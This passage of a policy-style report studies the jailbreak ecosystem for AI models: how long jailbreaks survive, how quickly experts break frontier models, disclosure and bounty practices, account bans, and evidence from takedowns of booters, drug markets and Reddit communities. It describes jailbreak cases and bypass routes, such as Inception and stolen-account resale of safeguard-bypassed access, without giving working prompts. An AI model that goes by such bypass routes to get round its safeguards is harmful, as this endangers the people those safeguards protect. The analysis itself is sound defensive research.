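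This argument works well for businesses that depend on a single mainstream model, but less well for sellers who can switch between several or who use open-weight models, where a jailbreak never expires. Hughes and colleagues also accept that safeguards won't stop a motivated attacker.

To measure properly how long jailbreaks last, researchers would have to test newly posted ones on the live models every day and record when each stopped working. Gasmi and colleagues planned retests, but the first was due after seven days, when many of the jailbreaks that forum members describe would already have failed.

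### How long experts take to break a model

The best figures on expert effort come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. The report compares two leading models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for forbidden biology questions took an expert 10 minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

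That comparison is imperfect because the expert did different work in each case. The earlier model had a publicly known weakness that the expert only had to find and apply, but the later model required the expert to invent a new jailbreak. Much of the 40-fold increase may therefore reflect the difference between looking up a jailbreak and discovering one. That difference still matters a great deal for shared jailbreaks, because anyone who could search the web might have repeated the first attack, while the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop something like the second.

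The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken models answered about as accurately as similar models without safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing safeguards with most of the leading AI companies, Davies also describes a 100% success rate, although the attacks have become much harder. Davies counts a jailbreak as universal only if it keeps producing accurate answers throughout a harmful project that involves many requests, so a single toxic reply doesn't qualify.

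A large online community could match an expert's seven hours of work in one evening if its members tried different ideas. If a hobbyist needed 20 times as long as an expert, the work would take 140 hours, and 400 members of a Discord server would put in nearly three times that by spending an hour each. But if they all tried the same few familiar ideas, they might learn little more than one person would.

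Progress has also been uneven. The institute found that basic jailbreaks that were easy to discover still worked on some recent models, while other models took specialists many hours to jailbreak. Even on a single model, safeguards were often much easier to bypass for forbidden requests outside biology. Some companies have built extra monitoring specifically for biology, and a subject with few innocent uses may be easier to block.

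More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them, so more capable models won't stop jailbreaks on their own.

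Later tests have focused on cybersecurity. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it also worked when the model was acting as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The test therefore shows how long the first jailbreak took to develop, but not how much longer a second would have taken.

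Some evidence on the next model, GPT-5.6, comes from the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's July 2026 system card, a report on how the company tested the model. According to the summary, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, and some took only hours. If OpenAI fixed the problems from each round before the next began, experts needed little time to break even the repaired versions.

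These testers had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning some inside knowledge of the system or access to parts of it that ordinary users can't reach. An outsider would probably have taken longer, though nobody seems to have measured how much. The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 isn't comparable with the seven hours in the biology test, because the subject, the model and possibly the testers' access were different. Companies' bounty programmes provide more data on breaks, but their rules vary too much for a simple comparison.

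### The safeguards of 2026 models

In 2023, separate filters added little protection. Shen and colleagues tested three with GPT-3.5. The best, from OpenAI, reduced the average jailbreak's success rate by nine percentage points, and the others reduced it by two or three. By 2025, the UK AI Security Institute was crediting improved safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes for the progress it had seen in safeguards against biological misuse.

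When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's classifiers passed the cybersecurity requests they detected to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Fable 5 therefore scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. A user who got a useful reply might have believed they had jailbroken Fable 5, when the answer had come from Opus 4.8.

People can also disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak. Anyone calculating the time to the first public jailbreak from news reports would get a few days if they believed the hacker, and would have no figure yet if they believed Anthropic.

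Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. The company can see more of its users' activity than anyone else, so its report is some evidence that none has occurred, but it doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks or ones the company hasn't noticed. Because the model is better at cybersecurity than its predecessor, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests. It says they make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch.

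For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that examine the model's internal activity as well as the text, and it used automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks that its safeguards should cover. For GPT-6 Astra, it also worked on the model's own refusals and on recognising harmful requests spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that gets through has therefore fallen by about four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

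That is a large improvement, but how long it lasts depends on which jailbreaks were tested. OpenAI chose them, and a model may do much better on attacks its developer already knows than on ones people invent after its release. In November 2023, GPT-3.5 also looked well protected against familiar jailbreaks until Shen and colleagues changed a few words in them.

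## What publication, bounties and account bans do to the spread

An AI company can usually block a particular jailbreak once it knows about it. How soon it finds out depends largely on whether the finder posts the jailbreak, reports it or says nothing. Companies try to influence that choice with bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. They also close the accounts of people who use jailbreaks and check who their customers are.

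### Three kinds of disclosure

People who find software flaws have argued for decades about when to publish them, and the same terms work for jailbreaks:

- Full disclosure means publishing the method at once, so that the company and potential attackers learn about it together.
- Coordinated disclosure means telling the company privately, giving it an agreed time to fix the problem (often a few months), and then publishing.
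- Withheld disclosure means never publishing the method, though the finder may announce that it exists or tell the company.

A jailbreak reported privately to an AI company can easily stay unpublished. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the bounty programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. It is also unclear whether they may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

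### What happens when people publish software flaws

The main argument for publishing a jailbreak is that it forces a fix, because a company can ignore a private email more easily than a public embarrassment. Attackers may also know the method already, in which case keeping it secret does little to protect anyone. The argument against is that publication gives the method to everyone who didn't know it.

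Researchers have measured how publishing a software flaw affects both fixes and attacks. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Telang and colleagues found that vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once a flaw was public. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraș searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that began before the flaw they used became public. They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which were not previously known to have been attacked that early. These early attacks lasted 312 days on average. After publication, the number of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times.

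The second study offers evidence for both sides. Attackers had known about these flaws for months before publication, as supporters of publication suspected, but publication brought in far more attackers.

A rough calculation can combine the two results. If a company would take 100 days to fix a flaw that only a few people know about, publication might cut that to 40 days. Total attacks would then fall only if the number per day stayed below two and a half times its earlier level. An increase anywhere near the largest that Bilge and Dumitraș saw would far outweigh the faster fix. But the number of attacks doesn't measure the harm they do, since someone with a secret method may choose more valuable targets.

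Attackers may need little information to develop an attack, as a recent case shows. On August 19, 2026, security researchers using AI models found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Word leaked in October, before the planned announcement. According to an account on Willison's blog, a security firm then mistakenly published a video of its working attack. The video gave few technical details and the firm deleted it, but copies spread and helped others develop working attacks sooner. Even so, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported successful attacks only on a researcher's decoy servers by October 26.

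### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

Publishing a jailbreak is in some ways less dangerous than publishing a software flaw. Software users have to install a fix, and many take months, whereas an AI company can update its chatbot for everybody at once. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes work out a software flaw by studying the fix. This is harder with a filter that stays on the company's servers.

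In other ways, publishing a jailbreak is more dangerous than publishing a software flaw. A software fix can remove the mistake that caused the flaw, but a jailbreak fix may block only familiar wording. Google doesn't accept jailbreaks in its disclosure programme, partly because it says fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. If Google is right, coordinated disclosure has no natural end date, because there may never be a finished fix.

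One jailbreak can also work on many companies' models. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, describes two that worked on several AI services with nearly the same wording. One of them, called Inception, affected services including ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and DeepSeek.

Agreeing on a publication date is much harder when a jailbreak affects several companies. If nine companies each have an 80% chance of fixing it within 90 days, independently of one another, the chance that all nine will is only 13%. Someone who publishes the jailbreak on day 90 will therefore usually expose some company's users, but waiting for every company to fix it could delay publication indefinitely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share information about such problems.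 Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the arrangement.

Delaying publication doesn't guarantee a fix either. 0DIN (2025), a company that pays for reports of AI flaws, published one jailbreak in November 2025, eight months after receiving it. Its entry lists 18 affected models from nine companies, including GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released the month after publication. The jailbreak therefore still worked on a new model after eight months' notice and then publicity. 0DIN rates its severity as low, which may explain why fixing it wasn't a priority.

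Publication can also make a jailbreak look more serious. Anthropic's proposed severity scale scores jailbreaks on capability and breadth, and adds points for how easy they are to use and to obtain. A public jailbreak gets the highest score for ease of obtaining, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. This makes sense as a measure of immediate risk, but if a company used the total to decide which reports to deal with first, the finders who kept their jailbreaks confidential would wait longest.

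### Fable 5 and Pliny's withheld jailbreak

Two jailbreak claims followed the launch of Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Pliny the Liberator made one publicly. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic disputed it, saying that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic could make this argument because Pliny had posted examples.

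The other claim did not need to spread among jailbreakers to have a much larger effect. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and, on June 12, barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

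People still disagree about whether the Amazon researchers found a serious jailbreak. Willison quotes Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and saw the government's report. She argued that the researchers made defensive requests, of the kind programmers need a model to answer, and then did several more steps by hand. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the small Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same demonstration.

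Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The report therefore inconvenienced every user, since they went almost three weeks without the model and then got a more restrictive one.

In July, Pliny announced a universal jailbreak but withheld the method, mentioning model bans and evidently referring to Fable 5. After June, jailbreakers who liked using these models had a new reason for secrecy, because publishing a jailbreak might lead a government to take the model away.

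Announcing a jailbreak without publishing it earns the finder some credit and doesn't give anyone a prompt to copy, but it does let other jailbreakers know that there is something to find. It also leaves the public with only the finder's word, which is a drawback given how the June claim turned out. Anthropic may be better able to check the claim, because it runs slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations to identify jailbreak attempts. A secret method that someone has tested on its servers may already have left a trace there.

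### The complaint about a "resolved" jailbreak

In December 2026, a researcher complained that Anthropic had stopped answering reports about a jailbreak that still worked. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the researcher's account and links to an article in IEEE Spectrum. In July, the researcher and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon's security centre had described seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic marked both as "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market launch, the researcher retried one of the two, called Inception, and found that exactly the same prompts still worked.

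CERT/CC's note confirms that Inception exists and affected Claude. The researcher is the only source for the later test and the unanswered reports. If the researcher's account is accurate, Anthropic may have closed the report without fixing the problem, or fixed it and then released a model in which it returned. Retesting every new model with old jailbreaks would catch both failures.

Other researchers also describe getting no real response to their reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak with screenshots of answers, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave tried Google's "thumbs-down" button, which gave no confirmation that the report had been received. They suspect companies stay silent partly for fear of lawsuits, since a record of the warning could later help someone prove negligence.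 Understaffed safety teams would also leave reports unanswered, so the lack of response is weak evidence of this motive.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would receive jailbreaks, grade them, tell every affected company and allow publication after a fixed period. CERT/CC has done this for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, which should help people who don't know whom to contact. An intermediary can pass on a warning and set a deadline, but it can't make a company fix anything. CERT/CC had already published a note about Inception, and by the researcher's account the jailbreak still worked on Claude.

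Both writers have a stake in the proposal. Barton-Cooper has had reports ignored, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for AI companies. Gleave's experience is still informative because he has contacts at most of these companies and says even he can't get them to commit to acting on a finding.

### What bounties compete with

A bounty has to compete with the finder's other options, mainly selling the jailbreak or publishing it for credit. Anthropic has warned that without well-paid ways to report a jailbreak, a malicious researcher may sell it on a black market.

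Bounties look competitive on price. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks of the classifiers it was testing on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A criminal service the size of WormGPT could hardly match that, since it is nearly as much as WormGPT's known income over eight weeks. However, a seller can sell the same prompt several times, and a dishonest one could sell it before claiming the bounty.

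The advertised maximum is also a poor guide to what a typical participant earns. Someone who spends 200 hours on the problem, with a 10% chance of winning $25,000, earns an average of $12.50 an hour. This would suit people who are much better than average or who would enjoy the work anyway, but it is poor pay for most skilled programmers.

Bounties appeal less to jailbreakers who want fame, because the non-disclosure agreements keep them from getting public credit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite comments on the website Hacker News about OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5. Many commenters objected to the enforced silence, and objected that participants had no way to appeal if OpenAI rejected their reports. People who comment on such an announcement may be unusually critical, and nobody knows how many skilled jailbreakers stayed away.

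Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, by contrast, pays nothing, but anyone can take part without signing an agreement, publish once they have settled the timing with the company, and warn other companies. Hobbyists who want recognition will probably prefer this programme, while people who might otherwise sell a jailbreak will probably prefer the paid one. Comparing the number and severity of reports to each would help show what motivates people who find jailbreaks, but the two programmes cover different subjects and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the figures.

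Some evidence suggests that several people often find jailbreaks for the same model. When Fable 5's suspension made the news, 0DIN announced that it already had 11 jailbreaks for the model. This is only weak evidence that attackers may know a method before anyone publishes it, because 0DIN sells security testing and gains from the publicity, the 11 may have been minor, and they came from people who were willing to report them. 0DIN also tests new models against every jailbreak that has ever worked, so a bounty can remain useful long after the first fix.

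Companies also search for jailbreaks automatically. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1 an hour, that would cost as much as 28 bounties of $25,000. Automated search doesn't involve an outside researcher who might want credit for a jailbreak or sell it. But the UK AI Security Institute reportedly still found universal jailbreaks before launch, so the search hadn't replaced human testers.

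### Account bans and the accounts people buy instead

Banning someone stops them only if they can't easily get another account, and a ban at one company has no effect at the others. A hobbyist may lose saved conversations and a paid subscription, and might decide that jailbreaking isn't worth the trouble. A well-known jailbreaker is harder to discourage. In *AI #168*, the newsletter writer thezvi mentions what seems to have been OpenAI's attempt to ban Pliny permanently. Pliny was still announcing jailbreaks in July 2026.

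Criminals can buy a replacement for a banned account. Trim, the seller of the scanning platform built on jailbroken Claude, reported paying an unauthorised reseller $4 for access. At that price, the effect of a ban depends on how quickly the company notices misuse. Replacing an account adds 10 cents to the cost of each request if the company closes it after 40 forbidden requests, or $1 if the company closes it after four. Someone who wants a single answer will hardly care, but a business that sends thousands of requests a month might not survive the higher cost.

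Resellers make bans even less effective because they can find new accounts and spread the cost over many customers. Some offenders use stolen access, as the French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's 2026 report did for a month. Closing a stolen account still interrupts the offender, but it also locks out the rightful owner.

The threat of a ban may also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that testing a model for harmful answers breaks companies' usage rules, and that the legal protection they offer security researchers may not clearly cover jailbreaks. Someone who finds a jailbreak by accident could reasonably fear losing their account for reporting it.

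The share of banned users who return within a month would be a better measure of success than the number of accounts closed, since one person may have opened ten of them. Companies could estimate this share from payment details, devices and reused prompts, though they would miss people who buy new accounts from resellers. Resale prices would help fill that gap, since a sharp rise after a wave of bans would probably mean that accounts had become harder to replace. No AI company appears to have published either figure for jailbreakers.

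### Identity checks and restricted access

Companies can also check users before giving them a capability, instead of banning them afterwards. Anthropic lets some customers use models without its usual classifiers after staff review whether the organisation is legitimate, follows Anthropic's rules and protects information well. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.5. As Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* explains, anyone could use the model, but only vetted users in its "Trusted Access" programme were supposed to get help with the more worrying cybersecurity requests.

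These arrangements should reduce professionals' demand for jailbreaks. A security tester with approved access doesn't need to look for a jailbreak on Reddit, and the remaining requests are more likely to come from people who couldn't pass the check. But a universal jailbreak, like the one the UK AI Security Institute found for GPT-5.5, could still give an unvetted user what OpenAI reserved for vetted ones.

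Restricting access to the whole model closes that route. Anthropic initially limited Mythos to roughly 50 organisations, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity* by the security expert Schneier. The model had turned flaws it found in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for its predecessor. Even if a jailbreak for Mythos had spread widely online, almost nobody who read it could have used it. OpenAI also first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the US government's request, as Willison noted in June 2026.

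Restricting access to the model also keeps most defenders from using it and makes access more valuable to steal. The extortionist who tried to reach an unreleased Claude model failed, but one attempt doesn't show how well 50 organisations can protect their accounts over a year.

Ordinary customers are much harder to check, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. and had cut off Willison's access by 10 p.m., because it couldn't tell which users it was still allowed to serve. A company could require identity documents from everyone, but honest users would have to hand over personal information, and resellers could recruit people to pass the check for them.

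Developers could use staged releases to measure the effect. They could compare the share of accounts that attempt jailbreaks, and the share that succeed, before and after a model moves from vetted partners to the public. The two groups would differ in many other ways, but no such figures exist now, so even rough ones would help.

### Watching the places where people share jailbreaks

AI companies can read public posts, so some Discord members asked one another to keep prompts off public sites. Large-scale monitoring is possible. In November 2025, Flare Systems, the security company that supplied the data for Dupont and colleagues, was collecting about 150,000 posts a day from 170 cybercrime forums and 29 marketplaces, and also covered more than 87,000 Telegram channels.

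It is less clear how much AI companies do this themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic said it was setting up a team to watch important jailbreak submission channels around the clock. Those channels cover people who choose to report jailbreaks, but not necessarily those who post them on Reddit or Discord.

Monitoring could shorten the life of public jailbreaks, but it also gives people a reason to move to closed groups. If 10,000 people used a public jailbreak for five days, that would be 50,000 person-days of use. If 200 people in a closed group used the same jailbreak for 100 days, the total would be 20,000. Driving jailbreakers out of public view could therefore reduce casual use considerably. However, the 200 who remained would probably be more skilled and determined, and a company would find it much harder to see what they were doing.

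Fear of monitoring may discourage some offenders from using mainstream models at all. Dupont and colleagues found that members of cybercrime forums worried about how AI would affect their operational security (their ability to avoid being identified). The study didn't measure how many gave up on AI for this reason, and some could have switched to an open-weight model on their own computers.

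## What happens when forums, sellers and services are shut down

Closing a forum or paid service affects everyone who relied on it, at least until they find another, while an account ban affects only one customer of one company. Police and technology companies have often shut down forums and services used for other kinds of online crime, and researchers have measured some of the results in detail. Only a few closures have targeted jailbreaking, and nobody appears to have published measurements of their effects.

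### What can follow a closure

Displacement means offenders move to another place, method or tool when they lose the one they were using. Deterrence means people stop, or do less, because they fear the consequences. Market shrinkage means total activity falls for any reason, including deterrence, sellers retiring or buyers failing to find a replacement.

Suppose 1,000 people each use a jailbreak once a week, and all of them get it from the same subreddit. Reddit then bans the subreddit. 600 people find jailbreaks on Discord, 250 look for a while and give up, and 150 stop because they're afraid of losing their accounts. Total use has fallen by 40%, with deterrence explaining 15 percentage points of the fall. A researcher who watches only Reddit will see activity fall to zero, while one who watches only Discord will see 600 newcomers and may conclude that the ban just moved the problem.

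A researcher needs a count of activity everywhere to tell whether a closure moved jailbreaking elsewhere or reduced it, and that count would probably have to come from AI companies' logs. Studying people who heard about the closure but never used the subreddit could help separate fear from inconvenience. Deterrence should affect them too, even though they didn't lose a source of prompts. Following the same people over time would also show whether later activity comes from old users or new ones.

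### Sellers of denial-of-service attacks

The best evidence comes from "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. A customer with no technical skill pays $10 to $20 for a month's access, and the booter floods a victim's internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Many victims are people playing online games. Like paid jailbreak services, booters rent customers an ability they don't have. Booters are much easier to study, because researchers can count attacks using decoy servers that booters try to use.

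In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used such decoys to test the effects of police action. They modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for steady growth and the time of year, and measured how far the actual number fell below the model's prediction after particular events.

The longest fall in attacks followed the closure of a forum section. In October 2016, after a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent, the large hacking site HackForums removed its booter section and banned booter advertisements. Attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks. In December 2018, the FBI announced three arrests and seized 15 domain names, which took seven booters offline immediately, and attacks fell by 32% for ten weeks. Two weeks after the seizure of a single large booter, Webstresser, attacks fell by 21% for three weeks.

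Court cases had no consistent effect. Attacks fell by 24% for three weeks after one sentencing, and by 40% for eight weeks after another that coincided with other police actions. Attacks did not clearly fall after several other widely reported sentencings.

A 32% fall lasting ten weeks removes about 6% of a year's attacks, and a 30% fall lasting 13 weeks removes about 7.5%. These reductions are real, but much smaller over a year than the headline percentages suggest.

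Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks dropped well below the model's prediction, then matched them to known events. With about a dozen police and court events in less than three years, some matches could be coincidences. Events also overlapped. The 13 weeks after HackForums closed its booter section included an international operation in which police arrested 34 people and questioned and cautioned 101, so the closure may not have caused the whole drop in attacks.

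The study shows two kinds of displacement. Before December 2018, three large booters shared much of the market. The FBI closed two of them, and as the market recovered, the third ended up with about 60% of it. Sellers also seem to have changed their methods. From March 2019, the booters' published totals kept growing while the decoys' count levelled off, apparently because booters were moving to a kind of attack the decoys couldn't detect. A researcher with only the decoy data would have wrongly concluded that the market was shrinking.

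*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of the December 2018 operation using five months of traffic data from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. It found only a temporary reduction in attack traffic, and one booter quickly returned at a new address.

Some offenders retaliate. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks after the Webstresser seizure, presumably because Dutch police had led it.

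#### Warning adverts

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency used Google adverts to warn people in Britain who searched for booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, that these attacks are illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, using an index that started at 100 for both countries. In 2017 the trend had a slope of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the US. During the campaign the American slope rose to 6.8, while the British slope fell to −0.1, which means attacks on British targets had stopped growing.

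This is the only intervention in the study with a natural comparison group, and it cost just a few thousand pounds. But a British court sentenced a teenager in a well-known booter case the month the adverts began, and in April 2018, during the campaign, police seized Webstresser and arrested its alleged administrators in Britain and three other countries. Either event could have contributed. Attacks on Britain jumped again after August, so any effect ended soon after the adverts did. Later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

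An AI company could show a similar warning at a better moment, when someone is trying to jailbreak its model. The NCA's message was simple because denial-of-service attacks are a crime. Jailbreaking often isn't a crime, so a company would have to warn people about losing their account or about the crime they seem to be planning.

#### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger operation. On December 14, 2022, police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating, and arrested seven people. Police seized 13 more domains the following May. The researchers had four sets of attack records, web traffic data, and messages from forums and Telegram. They also hosted the page shown on the seized sites, so they could count every visitor.

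Of the first 48 booters shut down, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 shut down in May returned, typically within two days. But the new sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones, although most had almost the same name.

Attacks fell by 20–40% after the first wave and recovered within about six weeks. The second wave had no clear effect. Visits to the returning booters stayed low while attacks recovered, so people were carrying out attacks some other way. The two largest booters survived both waves but didn't take over the others' customers this time. Small new booters accounted for much of the recovery.

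Even the 20–40% estimate may be too high, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. Two of the four datasets also show a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit.

Of the 23 booters that never came back, the operators of two openly gave up and tried to sell their software or find freelance programming work, and the rest left quietly. Forum members had mocked British officers' lack of skill five years earlier, but now more of them expected arrests, and few still believed that booters were legal. However, there were few such conversations, and greater fear of arrest doesn't necessarily mean that people stopped.

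About 75% of the internet addresses that reached the seized sites visited only one of them. Many customers may therefore have known only one seller, so the market could easily lose them when that seller shut down. But the count leaves out anyone who went straight to a surviving booter, and those people would look as if they had given up.

#### Cutting off payments

Payment companies, as well as police, can disrupt a seller. PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, and Collier and colleagues cite a study of one large booter in which only 11% of customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin. The booter probably stayed profitable, but a mere inconvenience lost it most of these customers. Closing payment accounts might work well against jailbreak services that sell to the general public, such as Kriminal, but it would do less to sellers whose customers already pay in cryptocurrency.

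### Drug markets and a ransomware gang

Operation Onymous closed Silk Road 2.0 and several other anonymous online drug markets in November 2014. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) compared online drug markets before and after the operation and found that its effect was limited in scope and duration. Many dealers retired, but prices didn't rise, so the remaining dealers were probably able to meet the demand.

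In 2017, in Operation Bayonet, police closed AlphaBay, a leading drug market, to drive its customers to Hansa, a rival that Dutch police were secretly running. Many moved there, and the police collected information about them before closing Hansa too. The trap relied on buyers and sellers needing a central market to find each other. Someone who loses a source of free jailbreaks needs only one person willing to share a prompt, so police would have trouble predicting where displaced users would go.

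The 2024 operation against LockBit, a gang that rented ransomware to other criminals, also targeted the gang's reputation. Police took over its website and used it to publish information about the gang. Vu and colleagues note that LockBit resurfaced a week later. Its return shows how quickly a gang can build a new website, but not whether its partners still trusted it. The number of partners who stayed, and how much they earned, would be better measures of that trust.

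Sellers of jailbroken chatbots have less of a reputation to attack. After Krebs exposed WormGPT's developer, the developer left HackForums, according to a forum member quoted by Dupont and colleagues. Other sellers kept using the WormGPT name.

### Banned communities on Reddit

Reddit's bans of other communities are a closer comparison for free jailbreaks, because the members weren't buying anything. In 2015, Reddit banned two large subreddits devoted to abusing fat people and Black people. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) tracked the members and compared them with similar users elsewhere on the site. More of them than expected stopped using their accounts, and those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech. The subreddits they moved to didn't become noticeably more hateful.

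*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) examined two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but the people who moved from r/The_Donald showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation.

Closures can also fail almost completely. Vu and colleagues mention a harassment forum that recovered a few months after several technology companies tried to force it offline in late 2022.

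Shutting down a jailbreaking community might reduce its members' activity less than shutting down a hate community does, because members can still use copied prompts alone, while people who enjoy abusing strangers with friends need those friends. The fall in newcomers is more likely to occur in both kinds of community, since a beginner can find a subreddit through a web search, while most Discord servers require an invitation.

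### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The clearest legal action against people who sold ways around AI safeguards is a civil lawsuit that Microsoft filed in December 2024 against ten unidentified members of a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and sold them, and users who made images with them, many of them sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented. The network got into customers' accounts with login details that had been exposed online, bypassed the safeguards and resold the access with detailed instructions.

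A court let Microsoft seize a website that the network depended on. When the filings became public in January 2025, members speculated about who the defendants were and blamed one another. Some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse other members, and one message described a service with more than 3,500 users, though the sender may have exaggerated. Others posted the lawyers' personal details and photographs. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States and was preparing to refer the case to American and foreign prosecutors.

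Microsoft presents these reactions as evidence of "a powerful deterrent impact". They suggest that members were frightened and no longer trusted each other. But frightened people may move to a more private channel, and Microsoft hasn't published counts of abusive images or stolen accounts from before and after the seizure.

Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases with entries up to June 2026, gives specific results for some cases but not for Storm-2139. It reports that seizing the offenders' infrastructure in one case cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%, and it reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for two others. According to the Storm-2139 entry, Microsoft cut off the group's income, but the entry gives no figure and mentions no arrest. There could be a criminal investigation that Microsoft can't discuss.

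Winning in court doesn't guarantee that the activity will stop for good. Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* reports that a judge ordered the operators of a network of infected computers to pay Google's legal fees, but that they had resumed some of their activity.

The Storm-2139 case is also a poor model for stopping people who share prompts. The defendants allegedly used stolen accounts, and Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) classifies the suit as a trademark case. Someone who posts a jailbreak on Reddit from their own account has neither used a stolen account nor infringed a trademark. There appears to be no record of anyone being arrested merely for sharing a jailbreak prompt.

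### Closures of jailbreak communities

Reddit's ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025 is the largest known closure of a jailbreaking community. Some members moved to Discord, but nobody seems to have published how many moved, how many stopped jailbreaking or how many already belonged to another community.

A researcher could still answer part of this question by copying the design of the 2015 study. They could match each account that posted in r/ChatGPTJailbreak with a similar account from another AI subreddit, then check whether the r/ChatGPTJailbreak posters went on sharing jailbreaks elsewhere on Reddit. Archived prompts would help with other platforms. If families of prompts from the subreddit suddenly appeared on Discord in January 2026, that would be good evidence of displacement.

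A short interruption could do more damage to a jailbreaking community than to a drug market. Members of cybercrime forums say that jailbreaks now often last a week or less. If a community takes six weeks to regroup, most of its members' saved prompts will have stopped working, and they will have lost the comments that told them which ones to try. A drug dealer who disappears for six weeks still has the same drugs to sell. The interruption does much less damage if the jailbreakers already have a second community to use.

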